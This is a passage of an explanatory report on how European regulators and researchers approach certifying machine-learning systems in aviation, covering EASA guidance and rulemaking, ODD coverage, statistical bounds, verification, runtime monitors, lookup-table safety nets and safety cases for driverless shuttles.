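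A Level 3 landing system is many years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and Level 3B around 2050.

### The rest of the framework

Learning assurance is one part of what EASA calls AI trustworthiness. An applicant must also account for the people who use the system, whatever remains unexplained about the model, and ethics. EASA's concept paper includes a method for scaling many of the objectives in these areas to the risk of the application.

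The first human factors question is whether the pilot can do what the design requires. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks about training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. For the runway camera, the applicant would have to show that a pilot notices when the outline disappears, knows who is responsible for what at that moment, and still has time to continue by eye or climb away. The concept paper also covers how the system and its user communicate and how each recovers from the other's errors.

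EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at the right time. Engineers and pilots need different explanations. A heat map of the pixels that most influenced a network may show an engineer that the network finds runways by their painted numbers and will fail where the paint has worn off. A pilot 60 metres above the ground instead needs to know whether the guidance is valid. Applicants must also ensure that the system records data, so that they can monitor it in service and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

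Where such methods leave part of a network's behaviour unexplained, the applicant has to reduce the remaining risk by other means, which EASA calls AI safety risk mitigation. The maker of the camera might add conventional software that compares the marked corners with the aircraft's satellite position and a database of runways, and blanks the display if they disagree. This software helps only if it does not fail in the same situations as the network.

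Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists the subjects of the ethics assessment: emotional attachment to the system, privacy, unfair bias, effects on society and the environment, gaps in competence, and loss of skills. The runway camera raises few questions about privacy or bias, but loss of skill is a safety concern because pilots who always have an outline may get worse at judging an approach without one. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reports that about two-thirds of respondents to an EASA survey expressed reservations.

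Applicants have to examine information security too, and EASA expects them to adapt their organisations, including staff competence.

### From guidance to a proposed rule

EASA developed this framework in guidance before it proposed any rule. Aviation Today (2021) reported on a preview that covered only Level 1, and EASA issued the final text, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, in December 2021. The second issue, from March 2024, added Level 2, refined the objectives for learning assurance and grew from 174 to 283 pages. This issue is still not binding, and EASA states in its foreword that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance".

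EASA can still apply its concept papers to a certification project through a special condition, which it can write when a product has a feature that existing rules do not cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* is one such condition and has been in final form since 19 April 2022. By the time of its second AI roadmap in 2023, EASA was already applying the concept papers to certification projects in this way. This lets work begin without waiting for legislation, but each applicant has to negotiate details that a general rule would settle for everyone.

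EASA published its proposed general rule, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers AI that assists people or works with them, and turns much of the learning assurance process into requirements. According to Halldale, organisations would have to define each system's operational domain, show that their training, validation and test data represent it, and keep the datasets independent. They would also have to set measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations in service. Models would not be allowed to learn during operation. To update one, its maker would have to retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

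Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that the consultation would last three months; it closed in March 2026. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings. This objection applies directly to Level 2, in which the system may act on its own under supervision. The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their processing. Taken literally, this would exclude most deep neural networks, including the runway camera's, however well they performed.

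EASA answers the pilots' concern with explainability for operators, human-centred design and limits on criticality, so that users understand what a system cannot do and can step in. It does not promise that anyone will understand every computation. EASA shares the association's narrower point that a system should not face weaker control because it is labelled "AI", and holds that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. EASA's formal replies to the comments were still outstanding on 10 September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

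EASA had promised a second proposal in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for individual fields such as aircraft design, flight operations and air traffic control. It had not appeared by September either. Until it does, the general specifications are not firmly connected to the rules under which a maker applies for approval.

Meanwhile, EASA has moved its guidance ahead of its rulemaking. On 3 June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules or knowledge) and Level 3. Level 3 includes operations in which the user is somewhere else or not present at all (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August, and in early December EASA still offered only the proposed version.

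The industry is writing a standard to go with the rules. EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment in Europe, and SAE International, its American counterpart, set up a joint committee in 2019. Their draft, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, would give applicants a detailed way to carry out learning assurance, as DO-178C does for conventional software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation from the committee, reports that SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, a sign of how contested the text was. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from non-members in August and September 2025.

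The committee missed its June 2026 target for publishing the standard. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026, and supporting information and worked use cases are not due until mid-2027. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's main worry was that the standard would arrive too late to support its rules, and the delay has confirmed that worry. The first edition will go no higher than DAL C, cover only supervised models that do not learn in service, and leave human factors and information security to other documents.

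### How the AI Act reaches aviation

EASA's timetable depends partly on the AI Act, although the Act's high-risk requirements (Chapter III, Section 2) do not apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 of the Act amends Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the basic law on civil aviation safety. Under the amendment, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. So a company that makes runway cameras gets new obligations only when the aviation rules change.

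Article 108 originally did this for rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. The amending regulation of July 2026 added the same paragraph to seven more articles (27, 31, 32, 36, 39, 50 and 53), which cover aircrew training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the text. Lawmakers called this a technical correction, but it has some effect on EASA's plans, because EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, had listed aerodromes among the fields outside Article 108. The duty now also covers aerodrome models, such as one that detects debris on a runway.

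"Take into account" is a fairly weak instruction. The July regulation requires the Commission to write machinery rules that reflect the corresponding requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. The aviation paragraphs set no such date, and they leave existing authorities and approval procedures in place. EASA can therefore translate the Act into aviation terms, and has done so quite freely. Waller shows, for example, how EASA matched its ethics objectives to the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight, and moved over-reliance on AI into human factors.

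The translation is still a large job. The terms of reference list 17 sets of aviation rules that EASA intends to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling. EASA planned to finish consolidating its framework in 2027.

### How much a good process can prove

Supervised learning suits the W-shaped process because reviewers can inspect a fixed, labelled dataset before training begins. Reinforcement learning has no such dataset. A system that learns to land in a simulator generates its own training data, which depends on the actions it tries, so reviewers would have to examine the simulator and the reward instead. Proposed Issue 03 begins to address this, but the industry committee does not expect its own analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning until mid-2027. Guidance for large language models is further off. EASA's roadmap includes them, but the 2024 guidance covers only machine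 learning and deep learning. EASA classes language models as hybrid systems, which the guidance leaves for later issues.

The limit on criticality may be harder to lift. EASA's stated reasons for it are limited experience and a lack of accepted assurance methods, and the amount of testing needed at higher levels also supports it. For large aeroplanes, the worst failure that normally leads to DAL C may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes roughly 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft flying eight hours a day would complete in about a year. For DAL B, the limit is once in ten million hours, and the same fleet would need about a century. A maker could therefore in principle back up its process with enough testing to check the result at DAL C and below, but at DAL B and above it would have to rely mostly on the process.

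Whether a process can support that argument is disputed. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft standard focuses on development rather than on the model installed in the aircraft. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for that model's accuracy, its expected error and the statistical confidence in it, its sensitivity to small changes in input, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, and the completeness of the data. Applicants must then provide specific evidence on each.

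EASA's objectives include much of this as well, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. EASA holds that the behaviour of a model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". This is clearly right about test scores. A score of 99.5% on test images is worthless if near copies of them were in the training set, and only records of the process can rule that out. Sound records make a test result believable, but they cannot turn a short test into evidence of a very low failure rate.

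Hardly anyone has measured how well the prescribed methods for conventional software work either, but those methods have decades of service behind them, while learning assurance has almost no record. EASA's caution about criticality also makes sense for this reason, because experience at DAL C and below could eventually justify use at stricter levels.

That experience has been slow to arrive. Daedalean once planned to have its traffic detection and landing guidance certified at DAL C in 2023, and to upgrade to DAL B for emergency landings in 2024. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first formal EASA approvals of AI by the end of that year. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, thought they might come within 12 months, first for systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun and then for traffic detection.

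No public announcement shows that EASA has certified a learned function for use on board an aircraft. When EASA listed its recent AI work for the Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026, it named concept papers, a proposed rule, a research project and a survey, but no approved product. The ten systems it displayed at its AI conference that week, including an aid to cockpit decisions, were competition entries chosen from 50 submissions.

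The United States has come closer with a very modest function. Collins Aerospace uses a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, a wrong one mostly wastes fuel, and the function is only DAL D. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that equipment containing this network complies, and recorded it in an approved issue paper, the American instrument for novel certification questions.

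## Operational design domains and evidence of generalisation

EASA expects an applicant to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) with test data and to put a bound on generalisation but, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out, it leaves the methods to the applicant. Researchers have been trying to supply those methods since about 2020, some with EASA. Many use aircraft collision avoidance as their example because, unlike camera systems, it has only a handful of numerical inputs and engineers have already computed the right answer for each combination.

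### What an ODD includes

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give the ODD, the set of conditions a system is designed for, a mathematical form. If n numbers describe a condition, then each condition is a point x in a space of n dimensions. The taxonomy X fixes the parameters and their ranges. The ontology consists of rules, R₁ to Rₘ, that relate the parameters to each other. The ODD contains every point that satisfies all the rules:

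ODD = {x in X : R₁(x), R₂(x), …, Rₘ(x) all hold}

For a camera that finds runways, the parameters might include latitude and the height of the sun. Two ranges that look reasonable separately can include impossible combinations, such as the sun standing 60 degrees above the horizon in Oslo, so a rule has to exclude them.

Car engineers use "operational design domain" (ODD) for the operating conditions of the whole vehicle. EASA calls the operating conditions of a whole system the "operational domain", and uses "ODD" only for the conditions of the part that contains the model.

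Intended use is the system's purpose, such as showing a pilot whether the aircraft is on the approach path. It does not specify how much glare the network must tolerate. The training distribution is the mix of conditions in the training data. Suppose the ODD is daylight approaches to paved runways, but nine in ten training images come from Spanish airports in summer. Snow beside the runway is then inside the ODD but almost absent from the training data. Conditions in service may differ from both. A customer in northern Norway will see snow and low sun on many winter flights, and may sometimes arrive after dark, which is outside the ODD. The maker can correct the lack of snow by collecting more images, but the night flights require an operating limit or a device that detects darkness.

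### Why coverage is hard

To measure coverage, engineers divide the range of each parameter into bins. A cell is a combination of one bin from each parameter, and might include low sun, wet concrete and a distance of two kilometres from the runway. Ten parameters with ten bins each make ten billion (10¹⁰) cells. A camera that takes 30 images a second would need more than ten years to record one image for every cell, even if every image fell into a different cell.

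Checking coverage one parameter at a time is much easier but proves very little. With ten parameters divided into ten bins each, ten images can fill all hundred bins if the first image has every parameter in its lowest bin, the second has every parameter in the next bin, and so on. Those images would cover only ten of the ten billion possible combinations of bins.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), proposes a way to make the number of parameter combinations manageable. The method merges parameters that describe much the same thing, uses physics to remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot matter, and then divides what is left into cells. Coverage is sufficient when every cell contains at least one test scenario.

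The method was tried on VerticalCAS, an open-source research system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It is a simplified version of part of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS II. Its inputs are the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until the aircraft are closest (60 bins) and the previous advisory (9 bins), which gives 55,296,000 cells.

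Two simplifications removed 99.7% of the cells, leaving 192,000. The other aircraft always flew level in the team's scenarios, so its vertical speed needed only one bin. The team also merged the nine possible previous advisories into one, reasoning that they do not describe the geometry of the encounter.

Physics then removed another 60%. The aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and the team counts a vertical gap of 100 feet or less as a near collision. With τ seconds to go, a conflict is therefore possible only if the gap in altitude is at most

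100 + 53.3 × τ feet

up to the 1,500 feet at which the ODD ends. Ten seconds before the closest point, any aircraft more than about 630 feet above or below is too far away to matter. The team also dropped encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells.

The 1.97 million rows of data from the team's earlier work filled only 2,001 of the 76,416 cells, or 2.6%. This is unsurprising, since nobody had collected the data with coverage in mind, but it shows that a large dataset can still have poor coverage. The method also lists the 74,415 empty cells, and engineers can simulate an encounter for each. For a runway camera, filling an empty cell might require waiting for fog at a particular airport.

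The physical limit on altitude is convincing, but the earlier simplifications, which account for most of the reduction, are less so. VerticalCAS contains nine separate networks, one for each previous advisory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). If engineers merge the nine advisories, a cell can count as covered when only one of the nine networks has run there. Dropping the diverging encounters is also debatable, since a wrong advisory could send an aircraft back towards the other one.

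Stefani and colleagues state that coverage is necessary but not sufficient. A cell counts as covered once one scenario falls into it, whether or not the advice was right. Their criterion is still stricter than the method used in an earlier study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, where the researchers sorted examples by mission pattern and operating environment and judged the resulting distribution by eye.

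### Deriving the ODD from data

All of this assumes that experts can write the ODD down. For weather and other complicated processes, they may not know how the parameters depend on each other. Christensen and colleagues therefore derive an ODD from recorded conditions.

Their method puts a smooth bump around each recorded condition. The bump has a height of 1 at the condition itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the method combines the heights of all the bumps at that point, α₁(x) to α_N(x), into one affinity score:

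α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Two recorded neighbours that contribute 0.9 each give a score of 0.99. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The team sets this threshold using held-back recordings, so that the method should wrongly exclude at most 10% of future conditions of the same kind.

The team tested the method on VerticalCAS and on HorizontalCAS, its counterpart for left and right turns, because the true ODD of each is known. They used 622,110 recorded states for VerticalCAS and 385,925 for HorizontalCAS, then drew a million new points for each. More than 99% of the points the method placed inside the ODD were in fact inside it. But the method identified only 59% of the points inside the true ODD for VerticalCAS and 46% for HorizontalCAS, because large parts of each ODD had no recorded states.

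This is the safer kind of error. A simpler method is to draw the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data. When the team removed a region from the VerticalCAS data and declared it off limits, the convex hull still admitted 55% of the test points from that region. The new method admitted 4%, and 0.6% after the team gave it examples of what to exclude.

The derived ODD shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. A dangerous condition that appears in the recordings stays inside the ODD unless someone labels it, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not test what happens when conditions in service differ from those in the recordings. Using such an ODD to judge the data behind it is somewhat circular. If the ODD is defined by where the maker has data, the data will cover it well by construction, and the comparison will not reveal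 gaps such as a lack of recordings in snow. The method is more useful as a check on an ODD that experts have written independently.

### How many samples a guarantee needs

Full coverage shows that the model was tested in every cell of the operational design domain, but one sample per cell is almost no evidence of how often it fails. Estimating the failure rate requires statistics. A generalisation bound is a limit, at a stated confidence level, on how far the true error rate may exceed the measured one.

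The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. Suppose a model makes errors at a true rate p, and testers measure a rate q on n independent samples. The probability that p exceeds q by ε or more is at most

e^(−2nε²)

If testers want this probability to be no more than δ, they need

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin ε of 0.001 and a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, n is about 6.9 million, because ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8 and 2ε² is 0.000002. This limits the error in the dangerous direction only. Showing that the true rate is within 0.001 of the measured rate in either direction takes about 7.25 million. For example, a runway detector might be allowed to misplace the corners in at most 0.5% of images. If it misplaces them in 0.4% of 6.9 million independent test images, its maker can claim to meet the requirement.

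The number of samples this formula requires depends much more on the margin than on the confidence level. Accepting a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong halves the number, but a margin ten times finer multiplies it by 100. The inequality also requires more samples than necessary when errors are rare. By the zero-failure formula used for conventional software, about 13,800 samples without an error are enough to show an error rate below 0.001 at the original confidence level.

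The calculation works only if the developers fixed the model before they looked at the test samples. A guarantee based on the training data would be far more convenient, because developers already have plenty of them, but it must allow for the fact that training selects the model for doing well on those data. The term ln(1/δ) therefore becomes ln(M/δ), where M is the number of models that training could have selected. A network with a million weights, each stored in eight bits, has 256^1,000,000 possible settings. With a million training images, the formula then gives a margin of about 1.7, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 1.

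More refined bounds help with some networks. In the *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues computed several for aviation models and obtained precise limits for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA acknowledges in its 2024 guidance that such bounds are usually too loose for large networks, and the proposed 2026 version splits the objective into two parts. The theoretical part remains as hard as before for a large network, while the other lets the applicant check generalisation on the trained model.

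### Correlated samples and changing conditions

A camera recording 30 images a second collects 6.9 million images in 64 hours of flight, which a test aircraft could complete in a few weeks. But consecutive images are too alike to count as independent.

At one minute per approach, the 6.9 million images come from about 3,840 approaches. If the network tends to get either all the images of an approach right or all of them wrong, the testers have only about 3,840 independent samples. The margin at the same confidence then grows from 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points, which is too wide to verify a requirement of 0.5%. Getting back to 0.1 would take 6.9 million approaches, and even these might not be independent if many were at the same airport or on the same afternoon.

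A change in conditions is a different problem, and more samples from the old conditions cannot fix it. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the average error over the mix of conditions that the test samples came from. Suppose a network misplaces the corners in 10% of images at dusk and in 0.1% of all others. If dusk makes up 1% of the test images, the measured error rate is about 0.2%. An airline that flies a fifth of its approaches at dusk will see about 2.1%, even though the network is the same, every flight is inside the ODD and the test was done correctly.

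Testers can measure the error rate separately for dusk, but then they need enough samples for dusk alone and for every other condition that might matter. At 6.9 million samples for each of the 76,416 cells in the DLR study, the total would be more than 500 billion. In practice, the maker has to use engineering judgement to decide which differences in conditions are likely to affect the model.

### The CoDANN and MLEAP projects

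EASA began to study these questions with Daedalean in the Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) project. The first report, from 2020, used the example of an aircraft that lands itself with a single camera, according to *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024). The report proposed a "distribution discriminator" to assess whether a dataset is complete. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that the report also distinguished two properties that people tend to lump together as robustness. A network can have either one without the other. A training algorithm is robust if changes to the training data make little difference to the model it produces, whereas a trained model is robust if small disturbances to its input make little difference to its output.

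Aviation Today (2021) summarised the first report as establishing that neural networks were technically feasible in safety-critical avionics. That judgement was reached jointly with a company that hoped to sell such systems, and no system was certified on the basis of it.

The second project lasted ten months and ended in May 2021 with a 136-page report. According to EASA, it was meant to cover topics the first had left out and to develop learning assurance further. It also examined whether graphics processors, the chips on which most neural networks run, could meet the rules for aircraft electronics. EASA and Daedalean's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) includes the appendix on this subject, which they had originally withheld as confidential.

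The EU's Horizon Europe programme paid for MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), the research project that EASA oversaw. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that makes tools for checking AI, did the work and reported in May 2024. They used three applications:

- Speech recognition for air traffic control, with a target of no more than 10% of words wrong despite noise and French or Chinese accents.
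- Detection of lightning strikes and dents in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy.
- Neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones.

The team identified more than 15 factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative, drawing on more than 80 publications and tools. It tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones and finally on the three applications. None of the methods could isolate even some of the factors. All of them needed an expert to interpret the results, and those tried on speech data produced nothing helpful. The team recommended using the ODD to specify what data to collect, and the trained model's mistakes to find what is still missing.

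Galibert and colleagues report mixed results with generalisation bounds and warn against relying on accuracy figures without examining the errors. An inspector may tolerate a damage detector with 95% accuracy if its misses are scattered small scratches, but the same accuracy is unacceptable if they are all lightning strikes near the wing root. The team also tried two ways of compensating for unbalanced data in the ACAS Xu networks, and neither clearly improved generalisation.

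On robustness, the team found that engineers can mostly prove properties only in the neighbourhood of particular inputs.

These results are at least two years old, and the rules have changed faster than the methods. EASA has since proposed a general rule on trustworthy AI and widened its guidance to further techniques. In September 2026 EASA still described MLEAP's subjects as "central to making AI assurance practicable". Stefani and colleagues found that EASA's guidance leaves open how an applicant should demonstrate the necessary completeness, the question MLEAP's first team had set out to answer.

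### Proving properties of a network

A robustness proof for the runway detector might show that if no pixel in a certain image changes by more than 2%, no detected runway corner moves by more than five pixels. The proof covers an unlimited number of variations on that image, which no test could do, but it does not cover other images or changes such as rain, which alters many pixels by much more than 2%.

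Abstract interpretation is one way to construct such a proof. It passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. This range becomes an input to the next layer, and the process repeats through to the final output. If the final range is acceptable, the property holds for every input in the starting ranges.

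Simple ranges don't record how quantities are related. If a later unit subtracts a from itself, the answer is always 0, but a program that uses only the range of a, 0.4 to 0.6, calculates a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate over many layers until the final range is too wide to prove anything, even when the network is safe. More elaborate shapes record more of these relationships but take longer to compute.

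Solvers avoid this loss of precision. They translate the network and the opposite of the desired property into a set of mathematical constraints and search for an input that satisfies them all. If there is none, the solver has proved the property; otherwise it has found a counterexample. Reluplex, the first solver of its kind made for deep networks, proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. But according to Christensen and colleagues, Reluplex's computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network. A later comparison of tools for collision avoidance found none that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

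The ten properties also covered only part of the network's behaviour. A proof that the network never advises a turn towards an intruder in one kind of encounter is valuable, but it does not show whether the network gives the right advice in every other kind.

### Runtime monitors

If engineers cannot prove that a model is right, they can add a runtime monitor, a separate program that runs alongside the model and warns the user or switches to a fallback when it detects a possible problem. Some monitors check whether conditions are still inside the ODD. Others check the model's output, as the satellite-position check does for the runway camera.

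The affinity score that Christensen and colleagues use to derive an ODD could serve as a monitor of the first kind. It falls gradually as the aircraft moves away from familiar conditions, so it can give a warning before the aircraft reaches the edge of the ODD. False alarms may be a problem. The threshold they use allows the method to reject 10% of valid conditions, and ACAS X updates its advice about once a second, so a monitor with this threshold could raise an average of six false alarms a minute. A more lenient threshold would reduce false alarms but would also admit more conditions that are outside the ODD.

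A monitor of this kind also has to measure the parameters of the ODD. An aircraft has instruments for altitude and vertical speed but none for glare on a runway, so the monitor would have to estimate glare from the same image that causes the network's errors. A second neural network could do that, but its maker would then have to define an ODD for the monitor and assure the monitor as well.

Errors can also occur well inside the ODD, where a check on operating conditions raises no alarm. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* proposes combining inherently safe design with run-time error detection. How much credit a maker can claim for a detector depends on how many real errors it misses. Suppose a network errs once in 10,000 images and the maker wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses fewer than 1% of those errors. The detector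 must catch about 300 errors without missing any, and finding that many takes around three million independent test images. Testers can produce errors faster by deliberately disturbing images, but they then have to argue that artificial errors are as easy to catch as natural ones.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

A conventional safety net does what a monitor does and also supplies the right answer. The clearest example is ACAS X, where such an answer exists.

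Its designers used a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft to compute the best advisory for every combination of inputs, and stored the results in a table. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes. Neural networks can approximate the table in a small fraction of the space, but they get some entries wrong, and a wrong entry could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

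In their August 2026 paper, Christensen and colleagues trained 40 small networks for HorizontalCAS, which stands in for ACAS Xu, and nine for VerticalCAS. They then ran every point of the table through the networks and stored the correct advisory wherever a network disagreed with the table. In operation, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest point in the table. If there is a stored advisory for that point, the system gives it. Otherwise, it uses the network's output.

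The HorizontalCAS networks were right at 99.65% of about 2.2 million points, which left roughly 7,500 entries for the list. The VerticalCAS networks were right at 97.77% of about 36 million points, which left some 800,000 entries. Including their lists, the two systems take up about 5 and 234 megabytes respectively. An answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation.

The team could legitimately train and test the networks on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake, because the table contains every input the networks will ever receive. The networks do not need to generalise, so the generalisation bounds and sample sizes that matter for other models are irrelevant here. The combined system agrees with the table at every point regardless of the networks' quality, although a worse network makes the list longer.

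The "100% correct" guarantee covers only the points in the table, and real aircraft are rarely exactly at one. HorizontalCAS has 41 values for the bearing of the other aircraft, on average nine degrees apart, so rounding may shift the bearing by four or five degrees. The original ACAS X tables interpolate between neighbouring points instead. In 2021, Damour and colleagues used an earlier safety net to prove agreement over continuous regions, but only for aircraft at fixed speeds that had already reached their closest point. No one has yet proved agreement across the full range of situations, including those between table points. A system that agrees with the table also reproduces any errors in it.

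Size may be a bigger obstacle. HorizontalCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full system would have about 1.2 billion points for each partition of the problem, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS. If the networks were still wrong at 0.35% of them, the list for one partition would need about 880 megabytes in the present format, more than the flight computer has. The team suggests a more compact format that would reduce this to about 55 megabytes, but that is still for one partition, and HorizontalCAS has 40.

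The approach does not work for cameras. A grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 256^10,000 possible versions, and no table gives the right answer for each. A maker can list the mistakes its network made in testing, but the list does not help in service because the same images will never occur again.

### Integrity levels reached so far

Researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional development assurance up to DAL C in a few applications, such as a runway sign classifier cited by Christensen and colleagues. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) had already set out a development process that needed no new regulation for less critical functions. This kind of assurance relies on a documented process and on tests. Galibert and colleagues see a place for purely empirical methods, such as field trials, only in low-criticality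 applications.

No public EASA approval of an airborne system, at any level, relies on cell-by-cell ODD coverage, a generalisation bound, a formal proof about a network, a runtime monitor or a lookup-table safety net. The DLR team compared its safety nets with EASA's objectives and concluded that the nets meet several objectives by construction, including those on generalisation and on verification against requirements. EASA has not endorsed this conclusion.

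Of these techniques, safety nets are the most likely to justify a level above DAL C, because they replace an estimate of the error rate with a complete check. But a wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic, and EASA will not initially accept machine learning at DAL A or B. The runway cameras and sign readers that could qualify at DAL C rely on test data, and there is still no agreed way to show that those data are complete.

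## Safety cases for automated driving

Road regulators require the maker of a driverless vehicle to argue, with evidence, that it is safe enough for the places where it will run, although there is no agreed way to show that test data are complete. Engineers call such a structured argument a safety case. It consists of claims, evidence, arguments and assumptions. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the shuttle gives way to every car on the main road". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results or a hazard analysis. The argument is the reason the evidence is enough to support the claim. Assumptions are what the maker takes as given, and if one is wrong, the argument may fail.

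### A shuttle at a junction

A driverless shuttle might run between a railway station and a hospital, crossing a main road with a 50 km/h speed limit and no traffic lights. The maker's top claim might be that the shuttle crosses this road with no more risk than a minibus with a human driver.

The maker first needs a rule for when the shuttle may go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, contains one for dry roads. Drivers on the main road should not have to slow down. If heavy traffic makes that impractical, the shuttle may make them brake, but only gently. The rule allows them 1.5 seconds to react and assumes that they then brake at no more than 3 m/s². While the shuttle is in its path, a car travelling at v metres per second must therefore always be at least this many seconds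 from the crossing point:

t = 1.5 + v / (2 × 3)

At 50 km/h this is 3.8 seconds, or 53 metres. If the shuttle takes 5 seconds to clear the car's path, the car must be at least 8.8 seconds, or about 122 metres, away when the shuttle sets off. The maker can now write a short safety case.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle sets off only if every approaching vehicle is at least 8.8 seconds away | Review of the planning software, simulated crossings, track tests | Nobody drives faster than 50 km/h, and the road is dry |
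| The sensors detect every vehicle at 122 metres or more | 3,000 recorded approaches, none missed | The recordings cover the light, weather and vehicles on this route |
| If the shuttle detects a vehicle late, it stops before entering the vehicle's path | Track tests with a dummy car that appears late | There is still room to stop |
| The shuttle does not set off with a blocked or broken sensor | Tests with simulated faults | The self-check recognises dirt as well as broken wires |

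The argument linking these claims is that a collision with crossing traffic can happen only through a bad decision, a missed vehicle or a fault, and that the maker has dealt with each.

A reviewer could question two parts of this safety case. At 70 km/h the required distance is 189 metres, so if the sensors reach only 150 metres, the case depends on drivers obeying the speed limit, and someone should measure their actual speeds. The detection evidence is also weaker than it looks. By the zero-failure formula, 3,000 approaches without a miss support a miss rate of at most one in 1,000. If the shuttle meets approaching traffic 200 times a day, that rate would allow a miss every five days. The maker needs more recordings, or a second sensor that does not fail in the same conditions as the first.

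An assessor using a checklist might have found nothing wrong, because the maker had done a hazard analysis, run track tests and simulated faults. In a fixed pass-or-fail test, such as the one for emergency braking, the authority chooses a situation and a threshold in advance, so a pass is good evidence about that situation and little else. With a safety case, the maker proposes what it has to show for the particular vehicle and route, and the assessor judges whether the reasoning is sound. This suits a trained model, because nobody can list all the situations that matter for it, but the outcome depends much more on the assessor's skill.

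### What the EU requires of the maker

Regulation 2022/1426 applies to vehicles that drive without supervision within a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park. It does not apply to software that assists a driver who remains responsible, such as Tesla's, which the Dutch authority approved through a different process. The European Commission calls the manufacturer's account of its safety measures a "safety concept", not a safety case, and combines it with fixed tests.

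The authority has to audit the company as well as the vehicle. It examines the manufacturer's safety management system, which covers how the company handles requirements, testing, failures and software releases, and how its departments share information. A manufacturer that passes gets a certificate valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must arrange periodic independent internal audits, and its suppliers must meet most of the same requirements. If the certificate lapses or the authority withdraws it, the vehicle may lose its approval. The audit can show that a company would probably notice and fix a problem with its shuttle, but a well-run company can still build a shuttle that fails to detect motorcycles.

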